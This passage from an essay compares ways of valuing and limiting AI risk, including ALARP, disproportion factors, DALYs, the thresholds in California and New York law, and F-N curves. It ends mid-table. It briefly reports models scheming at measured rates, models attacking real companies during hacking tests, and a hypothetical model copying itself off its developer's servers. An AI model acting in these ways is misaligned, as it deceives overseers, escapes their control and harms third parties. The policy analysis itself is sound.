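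Lawyers may object that proportionality has never meant arithmetic. The EU's Court of Justice asks whether a measure can achieve its aim, whether a less burdensome one would work, and whether its disadvantages are out of proportion to the aim. Judges answer these questions by giving reasons, and usually leave lawmakers wide discretion on complex policy. On this view, it is a mistake to read Article 56 as a failed attempt at a bank capital formula.

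The objection is right about the law, so the EU can enforce the article without a common scale. But this doesn't restore the incentive. Although a court can decide that a particular duty is excessive, a developer considering another $5 million of safeguards can't work out from the case law how much lighter its duties would become.

The capability tiers in the EU's code of practice don't restore the link between charges and risk either. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology notes that developers choose for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but fixing the tiers early stops them from relaxing the standard just before a release. A developer that substantially cuts its risk but stays in the same tier has met the same standard as before, and the tiers don't reduce its duties.

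## Choosing mitigations with the gross-disproportion test

Even a developer that pays no risk-based charge has to decide which safeguards to buy. If it could express every harm in dollars, it could spend each dollar where that dollar would avert the most harm, until the last dollar spent in each domain averted the same amount.

This rule works because safeguards have diminishing returns. If the last dollar spent against biological attack averts $3 of harm and the last dollar spent against cyberattack averts $1, moving a dollar from cyber to biological safeguards averts an extra $2. As the developer moves more money, it uses up the best biological safeguards and gives up increasingly useful cyber ones, so the gap narrows. Once the returns are equal, moving more money doesn't help. A developer that can also choose the size of its budget should keep spending until the last dollar averts one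 dollar of harm.

Suppose the example developer can buy two safeguards for $8 million a year each. The biological safeguard would halve the risk of an attack, averting 0.5 deaths a year. The cyber safeguard would halve cyber damage, averting $10 million a year. The biological safeguard therefore costs $16 million per death averted, and the cyber safeguard costs 80 cents per dollar of damage averted. The better choice depends on the dollar value assigned to averting a death.

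| Value of a death | What the rule recommends |
|---|---|
| Below $16 million | Buy only the cyber safeguard |
| $16 million to $20 million | Buy the cyber safeguard first, then the biological one |
| Above $20 million | Buy the biological safeguard first, then the cyber one |

People who value a death at between $5 million and $15 million would all buy the cyber safeguard first. But if the biological safeguard cost $4 million, the break-even value of a death would fall to $10 million, and the same people would disagree about which to buy first. Agent incidents are even harder to compare because they have no agreed value. An $8 million safeguard that cut them from 40 to 20 a year would match the cyber safeguard only if the average incident did $500,000 of harm.

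### Safeguards that create other risks

Some safeguards lower one risk and raise another. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. Developers use it to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, but it can also make models more likely to flatter users and agree with them (sycophancy). In the paper's example, a developer that uses the method to limit help with weapons may choose to accept the extra sycophancy.

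Safety testing can also cause harm, as it did in 2026 when models attacked real companies during hacking tests.

Other mitigations also involve trade-offs. A developer that stores and reads conversations to catch people planning attacks also exposes private conversations to its staff and to anyone who breaks into its servers. The harm from lost privacy and the harm from attacks have no shared unit. Removing biology from the training data could make a model less useful to terrorists but also to medical researchers. A developer could in principle measure both sides of that trade-off in deaths, although it would be very hard to estimate how many people would die because new drugs arrived later.

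The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, has a rule for safety measures that shift risk or create new hazards. If a measure shifts risk from the same hazard onto other people, the employer subtracts the added risk from the measure's benefit. For example, a fan that blows toxic fumes out of a workshop protects the workers but exposes people outside. If the measure creates a different hazard, the employer adopts it and separately reduces the new risk. For example, screens on scaffolding protect passers-by from falling tools, but workers could fall while putting them up, so the employer has to make that work safe too.

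Under this rule, a developer would subtract any damage its hacking tests did from the cyber harm they prevented. It would keep monitoring for attackers and separately protect users' privacy, for instance by limiting who can read conversations. This doesn't require deciding how much lost privacy is equivalent to a death. But HSE makes an exception when the new risk, properly controlled, would still be greater than the risk the measure prevents. In that case, an employer should not adopt the measure. HSE can make that comparison for the scaffolding because both risks are of injury, but a regulator would need a common scale to compare the privacy risk from monitoring with the harm it prevents.

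### Two limits and the region between them

HSE applies these rules as part of a wider duty to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Regulators usually combine the duty with two limits. Above the higher limit, the risk is intolerable, and the operator has to reduce it or stop, whatever the cost. Below the lower limit, the risk is broadly acceptable, and regulators do not usually press for further reductions. Between the limits, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

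According to Koessler and colleagues, the UK nuclear industry's limits make a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. A plant that exposed its neighbours to an annual risk of 1 in 100,000 would fall between these limits.

Limits on individual risk are a poor fit for AI catastrophes. If the example developer's one expected death a year were spread over eight billion people, each person's risk would be about 1 in 8 billion, about 8,000 times below the broadly acceptable limit. Yet the attack that creates this risk would kill 10,000 people. Some regulators therefore set separate limits for events that kill many people at once. HSE also thinks that decisions about individual measures should reflect the public's greater aversion to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each.

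### Edwards v National Coal Board

The test for the middle region is older than the two limits. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every underground road secure. An owner who failed could escape liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to avoid the breach. The Court of Appeal interpreted this phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), after a miner died and his widow sued.

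CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017) summarises the ruling that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner has to weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner is excused only if there is "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have. HSE still bases its guidance on both judgments.

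Unlike ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the ruling makes a measure compulsory even if it costs somewhat more than it is worth, and it puts the burden of proof on the duty-holder, the person or company that owes the duty. Raman and colleagues similarly want to require AI developers to demonstrate that their models are safe.

The burden of proof matters most when the risk is uncertain. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, written for its inspectors, notes that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If so, a duty-holder that has not already used the cautious end of the range can convincingly refuse a measure only if it costs more than the gross-disproportion limit multiplied by that factor.

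If the example developer cannot rule out a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a biological attack, ten times its best estimate, the biological safeguard might avert five deaths a year instead of 0.5, at $1.6 million each. This uncertainty could matter more than any dispute over what counts as "gross", because AI developers can rarely narrow such a probability to within a factor of ten.

### Factors of 2, 3 and 10

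HSE quantifies "gross" with a disproportion factor, the highest ratio of cost to benefit at which a measure is still compulsory. With a factor of 3, an operator has to spend up to £3 million to gain £1 million of safety benefit.

HSE traces its best-known disproportion factors to its submission to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In it, HSE proposed a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. HSE's nuclear specialists took these as a starting point, and its specialists in other hazardous installations adopted similar rules of thumb. HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely. These figures are not law, and the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to consider when deciding whether a cost is grossly disproportionate. HSE has no formula for choosing a factor.

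At $3 million per death and a factor of 10, the example developer must spend up to $30 million to avert a death, so it must buy the biological safeguard, which costs $16 million per death averted. At a factor of 3, the limit is $9 million, so the developer can refuse to buy the safeguard. The table shows whether the safeguard is compulsory at other values.

| Value of a death | Factor of 2 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
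|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | No | No | No |
| $3 million | No | No | Yes |
| $5 million | No | No | Yes |
| $10 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If preventing a death is valued above $8 million, the developer has to buy the safeguard at any of the three factors. Below $1.6 million, it can refuse at all of them. Between those values the answer depends on the factor, and it isn't obvious which one applies. The tiny risk to each person suggests a factor of 2, but the attack would kill 10,000 people, which suggests 10. HSE tells duty-holders to consider both individual risk and the severity of a major accident, but leaves them to judge how to weigh the two.

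### How much valuation remains

A duty-holder who calculates costs and benefits for the gross-disproportion test still needs a value for a death. In HSE's checklist, preventing a death is worth £1,336,800 in 2003 prices, or twice that if the cause is cancer. Preventing a permanently incapacitating injury is worth £207,200, a serious injury £20,500 and a slight one £300. A death therefore counts as much as about 65 serious injuries. The FAA's casualty measure counts a death and a serious injury equally, although it defines "serious" differently.

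The checklist gives the example of a chemical plant explosion that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. Eliminating the risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth £9,283. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to about £93,000.

HSE thus has a common scale for physical harm to people, and the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 limits its task to health, safety and welfare. Major-accident regulations add environmental damage. An inspector enforcing the 1974 Act doesn't have to weigh a death against stolen money or a violated right. An AI regulator with a wider remit would have to decide how to handle those harms.

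When the harm is purely financial, the test needs no valuation because cost and benefit are both in dollars. The cyber safeguard costs $8 million and prevents $10 million in losses, so it is required at any factor of 1 or more. But a large factor makes little sense here. At a factor of 10, the developer would have to spend up to $100 million to prevent $10 million in losses, which could leave society $90 million worse off. A small factor might still be reasonable as a margin for uncertainty.

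The test also cannot rank domains. At $3 million per death and a factor of 10, the developer has to buy both safeguards, for a total of $16 million. If it has only enough engineers to build one this year, the test doesn't determine which to build first. A regulator that used a factor of 10 for deaths and 1 for financial damage would be setting an exchange rate between the two. It would require developers to spend up to $30 million to avert one death but only up to $1 to avert $1 of damage, so at the margin a death would count as $30 million of damage, ten times its official value.

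Within a single domain, the test can give a different answer from the cost-effectiveness rule. When several options pass, HSE expects the duty-holder to adopt the one that leaves the least risk, even if a less protective one is much cheaper. Suppose a basic biological safeguard costs $2 million and averts 0.4 deaths a year, while a better one costs $8 million and averts 0.5. The extra $6 million averts only 0.1 deaths, or $60 million per death, twice the limit of $30 million. But HSE's guidance compares each option with the present situation, not with the next cheapest option, so both safeguards pass. On a literal reading, the developer has to buy the $8 million safeguard.

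HSE also counts only the duty-holder's own costs. If a filter blocked legitimate biology questions, the developer could count its lost sales but not the researchers' lost time. HSE ignores a company's size and finances when judging whether it has done enough, so a small developer would face the same test as a large one with the same risks and costs.

The cost of delay is harder to classify. An oil company that shuts a platform for repairs can sell the oil later, so HSE lets the company count little more than the interest on the deferred income as a cost. A delayed AI model may lose its value as competitors release better ones. Its developer could argue that most of the revenue from those months is permanently lost, which would make it easier to call a long pause for safety work grossly disproportionate.

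### Good practice instead of calculation

In most cases nobody does this arithmetic. Inspectors usually compare what an employer does with relevant good practice, meaning controls that HSE accepts as meeting the duty. An employer that adopts them doesn't have to work out the risks and costs itself because, as HSE explains, those who established the practice will already have considered them. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* reserves formal techniques such as cost-benefit analysis for high hazards and complex or novel situations. Even there, a duty-holder can use the analysis to depart from good practice only if the alternative is clearly at least as effective.

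Good practice therefore doesn't eliminate valuation. Somebody once judged that a guard rail was worth its cost, and later employers rely on that judgement.

Frontier AI has few such judgements to rely on. Feakins and colleagues list the lack of settled regulations and industry standards among the biggest obstacles to setting safety requirements for AI. Common practice among developers is not a safe substitute, since HSE warns that even a universal industry practice may fall short of the duty. US courts have taken a similar view since a 1932 case about tugboats, which *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites to argue that courts may hold AI developers to reasonable measures even where the industry doesn't use them. The paper also reports that many leading developers did not appear to follow US government guidance to have a plan for halting development of unacceptably risky systems.

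Developers could still agree on good practice one domain at a time, as the nuclear and chemical industries did. Specialists could agree how to protect model weights or isolate a hacking test without knowing the value of a death relative to a data breach. But agreement would take time, and practices could become outdated when a new model had abilities the specialists had not considered.

### Vagueness and excess caution

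Koessler and colleagues report that critics call ALARP vague and say it encourages harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation. The strongest recent complaints come from the UK nuclear industry. Many people told the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), an independent group the government appointed to review nuclear regulation, that uncertainty over the words "reasonably practicable" had fostered risk aversion and a reluctance to challenge decisions, adding cost and delay.

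The Taskforce published its final report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), that November. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Taskforce recommended that the government give regulators statutory directions on how to interpret ALARP. In *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, Nail (2025) notes that the UK's highest court examined the gross-disproportion test in 2011. Nail also expects one of the Taskforce's recommendations to affect safety regulation well beyond nuclear power.

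In March 2026, the UK government promised to complete its nuclear reforms by the end of 2027 (*Overhaul of nuclear system to speed up building and cut costs*). *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports a think tank's finding that only 10 of the 47 recommendations had made significant progress by September, and that clarifications on how to define risk were more than 90 days late. The nuclear regulator is separately revising the principles its inspectors use to assess safety, and expects to publish the final version in December 2026 (nuclear-news, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026).

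HSE says the flexibility that critics call vagueness is deliberate. "Reasonably practicable" lets a regulator set a goal without prescribing a method, although HSE accepts that judging whether a risk meets the goal can be difficult. This flexibility is useful for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

The objection that the test is too cautious is harder to answer. With each death valued at $3 million and a factor of 10, an operator may spend $30 million to save one life when the same money could save ten people elsewhere at $3 million each. HSE defends this bias partly as compensation for imprecise estimates, because underestimating a large risk does more harm than underestimating a small one. That argument is stronger for AI than for most industries, since AI risk estimates are less precise. But it supports only a margin that matches the uncertainty, and a regulator that demands cautious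 inputs and then applies a factor of 10 may be allowing for the same uncertainty twice.

### Proposals for AI

Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, some of whom work at HSE, applied the principle to a model that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025). They compared using a human inspector, the model alone, and a hybrid in which the model refers suspected serious defects to the inspector. The human check costs £350 per image, and for simplicity they assumed the inspector makes no mistakes. The model's errors can lead to unnecessary repairs or weld failure.

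For a sound weld, the expected cost was £350 with the inspector and about £44 with the hybrid. For a cracked weld, it was £1,350 with the inspector and about £3,441 with the hybrid, because the model sometimes missed the crack. If the three types of defect are equally common, the hybrid is cheaper overall only when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound.

They also calculated the value of testing the model further, which was at most £5,107 for 100 welds with one serious type of defect. They treated the risk as ALARP once further testing would cost more than its benefit, which is ordinary cost-benefit analysis with a factor of 1. Under the gross-disproportion test with a factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to about £51,000. The method also relies on every outcome, including a failed weld, having a price in pounds, so it does not show how to handle harms that have no price.

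Feakins and colleagues propose using ALARP for frontier AI as part of a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The developer would identify hazards from the start of development, remove those it could, and reduce and document the rest. To address dangerous biological knowledge, the developer might begin with training from human feedback, add further guardrails, and then train the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. They cite a result from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, showing that this last method cut the rate of scheming (covertly pursuing other aims) from over 10% to under 1%.

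To decide whether the remaining 1% was as low as reasonably practicable, a developer would need to know what harm it could do and what reducing it further would cost. Company safety frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds and don't usually require developers to work out the harm. Ziosi and colleagues observe that relying on these thresholds makes safeguards harder to justify, because the safeguards no longer relate to concrete accidents.

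Feakins and colleagues also think ALARP can help with the most extreme risks. They write that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would appear infinite, and that ALARP eases this problem by letting the developer stop when further measures would be grossly disproportionate. But if the severity really is infinite, any reduction in the chance of extinction would have infinite benefit, and no finite cost could be disproportionate to it. A developer could justify stopping only by putting a finite value on extinction, which is harder to agree on than the value of a single death.

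## Deaths, life-years and other partial units

Regulators can count deaths without agreeing on the dollar value of a death. The count is a ratio scale, so it supports all four operations as long as every harm in scope is a death. Health and safety bodies have extended the count to injuries, small personal risks and years of illness, and each extension requires a judgement about how one harm compares with another.

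### Expected deaths and weighted injuries

The expected death is the simplest of these units, already used for the example developer's biological risk. A death at 20 counts the same as a death at 85, and a survivor who can never walk again is not counted. Defenders of the unit reply that they give every life equal weight on principle, and that deaths are easier to verify than injuries.

Britain's railways needed a unit that included injuries, because most rail accidents kill nobody. For many years the industry's safety body, the Rail Safety and Standards Board, counted 10 major injuries, 200 reportable minor injuries or 1,000 slighter injuries as equal to one death. A year with 3 deaths, 40 major injuries, 400 reportable minor injuries and 2,000 slighter ones came to 3 + 4 + 2 + 2, or 11 "fatalities and weighted injuries".

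The weights set how much each physical harm counts relative to the others, and other organisations choose different weights. HSE's figures make a death equal to about 65 serious injuries, or between six and seven permanently incapacitating ones. The rail category of major injury includes both broken arms and amputations, so its single weight averages very different harms. A total can also hide an important change, such as a rise in deaths during a year with fewer bruises. The usual remedy is to publish the separate counts beside the total.

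### Micromorts

Ronald Howard, a decision analyst at Stanford, introduced the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death, to help people think about small risks to themselves. In a country of 60 million people where 600,000 die each year, the average person faces 10,000 micromorts a year, or about 27 a day.

Micromorts also show where the value of a statistical life comes from. If each of a million people would pay $10 to avoid one micromort, together they would pay $10 million to avoid one expected death. The price holds only for small risks, since someone who accepts $10 to take on one micromort would not accept $10 million to die for certain.

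Micromorts added across a population equal expected deaths, so they have the same gaps. Like limits on individual risk, they also make a catastrophe look trivial. The example developer's biological risk is about 0.0001 micromorts per person per year, far less than the risk of a single parachute jump. Critics add that equal numbers of micromorts are not equally acceptable, because the parachutist chose the risk and the victims of an AI-assisted attack did not. The unit measures only the size of a risk, so a regulator has to deal with consent separately.

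### Disability-adjusted life-years

The disability-adjusted life-year, or DALY, measures lost time in good health:

DALYs = years of life lost + (years lived with a condition × its disability weight)

The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. A person who dies at 40 instead of 80 loses 40 DALYs. If blindness has a weight of 0.19, a person who goes blind at 40 and lives to 80 loses 40 × 0.19, or 7.6 DALYs.

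Christopher Murray (not the Murray of the AI risk models) and Alan Lopez developed the measure in the early 1990s for a World Bank report and for the Global Burden of Disease study, which compares the harm from different diseases. The study's first weights came mainly from panels of health professionals, who judged how many people they would have to spare from a condition to do as much good as saving a given number of lives.

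For the 2010 edition, the researchers instead surveyed about 30,000 members of the public in several countries. Respondents read short descriptions of two people and chose the healthier one. These answers only ranked the conditions, so the researchers got numbers by fitting a statistical model to how often people disagreed. They then fixed the ends of the scale with questions that compared preventing deaths with preventing illness. The weight for blindness fell from about 0.6 to about 0.2, although the condition had not changed.

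A death at 75 counts for far fewer DALYs than a death at 20, which some people consider fair and others consider discrimination against the old. The original measure also gave extra weight to years lived in early adulthood and discounted future years by 3% a year, which cut 40 lost years to about 23. The 2010 edition dropped both adjustments.

The economists Sudhir Anand and Kara Hanson objected in 1997 that DALYs ignored people's circumstances, since blindness is a much greater burden for someone without money or support. Disability advocates object that the weights imply that disabled people's lives are worth less. Supporters reply that the weights describe loss of health, not a person's worth, which is a fair defence of the newer surveys because they ask about health. But a government that uses DALYs to decide whom to protect still treats the weights as a measure of what matters.

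To compare the units, suppose attack A kills 100 people and blinds 1,000, while attack B kills 250 and injures nobody. Every victim would otherwise have lived another 40 years in good health.

| Unit | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 100 | 250 |
| Deaths and injuries, with rail weights | 200 | 250 |
| Casualties, counting a death and a serious injury equally | 1,100 | 250 |
| DALYs, with a weight of 0.19 for blindness | 11,600 | 10,000 |

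Attack B is worse on the first two measures, and attack A is worse on the other two. All four are legitimate ratio scales, and both attacks cause only physical harm.

None of the units gives extra weight to many deaths at once, so a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of 10,000 deaths counts the same as one certain death every year.

### The units in AI risk models

Most quantitative AI risk models use one unit each. In Murray and colleagues' six-step method, the modeller picks a domain in the first step, and the domain usually determines the unit for the remaining steps.

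Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine types of cyberattack and expressed the results as expected economic damage per year. In seven of the nine, the best AI systems at the time raised the estimated damage. The team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Nine specialists' estimates for one scenario varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than for probabilities. Using money as a shared unit therefore did not bring the specialists close to agreement on the size of the loss.

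One of the scenarios involves disrupting infrastructure. A long blackout can kill people who depend on medical equipment, but a total of economic damage leaves out those deaths unless someone assigns them a monetary value.

Adding up harms in money also lets many small losses outweigh rare large ones. Anterola and colleagues estimate about $68 billion a year in extra cyber harm, of which $19.2 billion comes from roughly 1.9 million additional successful phishing attacks and account takeovers at $10,000 each. National-scale attacks, at $10 billion each, add only about $2.4 million a year because they are so rare in the model. These figures depend on illustrative inputs, but a regulator concerned with catastrophes could learn little from the total alone, since about 73% of it comes from the two least sophisticated groups of attackers.

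Casualties are the natural unit for biological and chemical weapons. In *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, Kim and Potluri (2025) tested a version of Meta's Llama 3 with weakened safeguards. They estimated the chance that every step in the model's instructions for making a weapon would work, then multiplied it by the average casualties in past attacks with that weapon. For the nerve agent sarin, a 0.82% chance of success times 2,315 casualties gives about 19 casualties per attempt. They multiplied this by 30, the number of US mass murders in 2017, to get 568 expected casualties a year, which in effect assumes that every mass murderer would try sarin instead.

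The average of 2,315 casualties per attack counts an injury the same as a death. The five past sarin attacks killed at least 1,875 people and injured at least 9,700. Counting only deaths would give 375 per attack and a score of about 3. The rail weights would give a score of less than 5 even if every injury were major. The choice of unit therefore changes the score by a factor of four to six. Uncertainty about probability can matter more. For anthrax, two human experts put the chance of success at 16.5%, while the method put it at 1.18%. Using the experts' estimate would make the score 14 times higher. Kim and Potluri treat their scores as order-of-magnitude estimates.

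Anterola and colleagues use no unit of harm for automated AI research. Their proposed threshold is reached when a model makes AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. Faster progress could worsen many risks, so they could not tie it to a single path to harm. They therefore use a different unit in each of their three domains: dollars, casualties and speed.

Murray and colleagues would ideally like a "total risk" number to compare with a limit, but they found that credible estimates required so much detail that they had to cover fewer scenarios. Covering more cyber scenarios would improve the total in dollars but would still leave out casualties from a biological attack. If every model estimated deaths and dollar losses separately, a regulator could add up each across domains, which would be a modest improvement.

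### Exchange rates implied by the word "or"

Laws on frontier AI use both deaths and dollar losses as measures of harm without adding them together. SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), sets one threshold at 50 people killed or seriously injured and another at $1 billion in damage. Dividing the dollar threshold by the number of people gives $20 million per person.

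New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same two figures, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill from July 2026, also uses them.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as death or injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls this wording vague and notes that it sets no tolerance for any specific risk. If "thousands" means 2,000 to 9,000 and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion to $900 billion, treating the two thresholds as equivalent implies a figure between $22 million and $450 million per person killed or injured.

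| Definition | People killed or injured | Damage | Implied value per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier draft of SB 53 | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53 as enacted | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| RAISE Act as amended | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Federal bill, July 2026 | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | thousands | hundreds of billions of dollars | $22 million to $450 million |

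The case for treating these figures as valuations is that lawmakers applied the same duties to both sizes of harm, so they apparently considered the two about equally serious. Economists often infer how much people value safety from choices like this. The $20 million figure is also not far from the roughly $10 million to $15 million that US agencies use as the value of a statistical life.

But the $20 million figure applies to a serious injury as well as a death, and no agency values the two equally. At HSE's ratio of 65 serious injuries to one death, 50 serious injuries would be worth less than one death.

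The legislative history of SB 53 also suggests that the thresholds are not valuations. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a draft with a threshold of 100 people, and a later Assembly analysis gives 50. The dollar figure stayed at $1 billion, although its scope changed from damage to "rights in money or property" to property damage or loss. If the thresholds were valuations, the implied value of a person would have doubled between drafts. Lawmakers more likely wanted to cover smaller disasters and liked round numbers. *Congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a forum post on the federal bill, suggests that the thresholds are "as low as they think they can get away with".

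These laws join their figures for the two harms with "or" and never combine the harms, so they don't let people trade one for the other as an exchange rate would. The figures equate the two harms at one point at most. A rule that adds fractions of separate limits does combine the harms, and so sets an exchange rate for every mixture of the two.

That point could still influence developers. A company that organises its safety work around the legal definition may put as much effort into preventing a $1.1 billion property loss as into preventing 60 deaths, whatever the lawmakers intended. The implied rate is therefore a useful check on a draft law, but it is weak evidence of what a legislature thinks a life is worth, and a regulator should not use it to add up risks.

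### Harms outside every unit

Deaths and dollars cover only part of what people fear from AI. Raman and colleagues list eight categories of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, model autonomy, persuasion and manipulation, deception, toxic content, discrimination, and socioeconomic disruption. The units above fit the first two fairly well. An early draft of their report covered only malicious use, but after workshops they added harms that build up gradually, such as discrimination by AI systems in critical services. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for bias or labour-market effects.

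Violations of rights sometimes have a measurable cost. If software wrongly refuses someone a $5,000 benefit, the applicant loses $5,000 whether the cause was a typing error or the applicant's ethnicity, so a measure in money leaves out the discrimination. Counting victims would include it, but would give a brief inconvenience the same weight as a wrongful imprisonment.

Damage to democratic processes is even harder to count. Suppose AI-generated messages trick 10,000 people into not voting. This could change who governs if the election is close but not if it is a landslide, though it would wrong the same number of people either way. Neither case need involve deaths or property damage.

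For loss of control, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) borrows a monetary threshold from a 2011 US government assessment, which counted an event as national in scale if it caused at least $1 billion in economic damage, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. It charts severity by converting dollar amounts to a logarithmic scale that reaches 100 at $550 trillion. On this scale, $1.4 billion scores about 62 and $14 billion about 69. Two events that each cost $1.4 billion would together score about 64, not 124, so the scores, unlike the dollar amounts, cannot be added.

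Money can measure the damage an uncontrolled system does, but not the loss of control itself. A model that copied itself to an outside server and then did nothing would use a little computing time and kill nobody. SB 53 covers models that evade their developer's control, but only where this could contribute to reaching one of its two thresholds. Expected deaths can include deaths that might follow later, if somebody estimates their probability. A one-in-a-million yearly chance that everyone dies equals about 8,000 expected deaths a year. But the count would be zero if people permanently lost control of their future and nobody died.

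## Frequency limits for events that kill many people

Expected deaths give no extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, so many safety regulators also limit how often such accidents may happen. They draw these limits on an F-N curve, which plots the yearly frequency F of events that kill N or more people.

### Building the curve

An analyst lists the possible accidents and estimates how often each would occur and how many people it would kill. The analyst then sorts the list from most deaths to fewest and keeps a running total of the frequencies, which gives F. The table shows this calculation for an invented chemical plant.

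| Accident | Deaths (N) | Frequency per million years | Frequency of N or more deaths (F) | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic cloud | 400 | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Tank explosion | 60 | 100 | 110 | 167 |
| Pipe fire | 3 | 2,000 | 2,110 | 3,333 |

The figure of 110 for the tank explosion includes the toxic cloud, because an accident that kills 400 people also kills "60 or more". The plant passes because F is below the limit in every row.

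The limit comes from the formula F = C/N^a, where C is the yearly frequency allowed for accidents that kill at least one person and a is the slope. Here C is 0.01 and a is 1. Analysts usually plot both axes on logarithmic scales, which turns the formula into a straight line.

### What the slope expresses

If the limit line has a slope of 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer. Frequency multiplied by deaths is the same everywhere on the line, so the limit is neutral about accident size. With a slope of 2, the larger accident has to be 100 times rarer, which reflects an aversion to many deaths at once.

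The aversion can become extreme. Høj's *F-N Criterion lines* shows that a slope of *a* amounts to counting an accident with *N* deaths as *N*^*a* separate deaths. If preventing one death is worth 7 million Swiss francs, then with a slope of 2, preventing an accident that kills 1,000 people is worth 7 trillion francs, or 7 billion per victim. Preventing one that kills 10,000 would be worth 700 trillion francs, more than seven times what the world produces in a year.

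It is reasonable to count a catastrophe as worse than the same number of deaths spread over many years, because it can overwhelm hospitals and disrupt a whole region. But at high death tolls, small changes in the slope have large effects. An event that kills 10,000 people would count as about 63,000 separate deaths with a slope of 1.2 and as 100 million with a slope of 2. Høj recommends estimating the indirect harm from large accidents and adding it explicitly.

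### Limits in use

The UK limit comes from HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which proposed that a single accident killing 50 or more people should be intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE generalised this figure from a political decision about one group of industrial installations, at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living around them, and after improvements ministers judged the risk just tolerable.

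HSE says the limit applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. An AI-assisted attack is even less like an accident at a chemical plant than those events are. HSE also describes its limits as guidelines to be interpreted with common sense.

The UK has not enforced the limit strictly. By 2009, HSE's estimates suggested that about 50 of some 1,400 major-hazard sites exceeded it. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers such sites, the policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks, where the danger lay in the number of people who might die together. Operators were to look for low-cost improvements voluntarily.

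The Netherlands has also treated its limit as guidance. Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a briefing for local officials, explains that Dutch "group risk" had an orientation value but no hard legal limit. The more people an accident could kill, the lower its probability was supposed to be, but municipalities had some freedom to decide how to handle group risk.

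The Dutch government then moved away from the curve after a review found it did not match how officials and residents thought about risk. Under a new Environment Act, in force since January 2024, planners instead map "attention areas" where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. Authorities must still consider group risk, but Provincie Zuid-Holland (2023) adopted rules that let it do so in words instead of numbers in some cases.

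Numerical limits differ widely between countries. Koessler and colleagues report that the acceptable yearly frequency of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million, for the transport of dangerous substances in the UK, to 1 in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. The frequency considered unacceptable is 1 in 10,000 under the UK limits and 1 in a billion under the Swiss limits. Both Swiss limits are therefore 100,000 times stricter.

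Those figures come from the US Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), a survey by Ehrhart and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories. For trains carrying natural gas, the survey recommends treating risk above 10⁻³/N as unacceptable and risk below 10⁻⁵/N as acceptable. Between these limits, an operator would have to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable, and the regulator would then decide. The survey rejects setting the limits by cost-benefit analysis, partly because that would require a value for a human life, but acknowledges that any choice of limit is subjective.

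### The example developer

The example developer has a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 10,000 people. Read literally, the UK criterion would not make this risk intolerable. It sets one limit, 1 in 5,000 per year, for all accidents that kill 50 or more people, and the developer's risk is half that.

Distinguishing them requires extending the limit to larger numbers of deaths. The table extrapolates several of the limits to 10,000 deaths, but no regulator has endorsed these extrapolations for AI.

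| Limit and slope | 10,000 deaths allowed once in | Developer exceeds the limit by a factor of |
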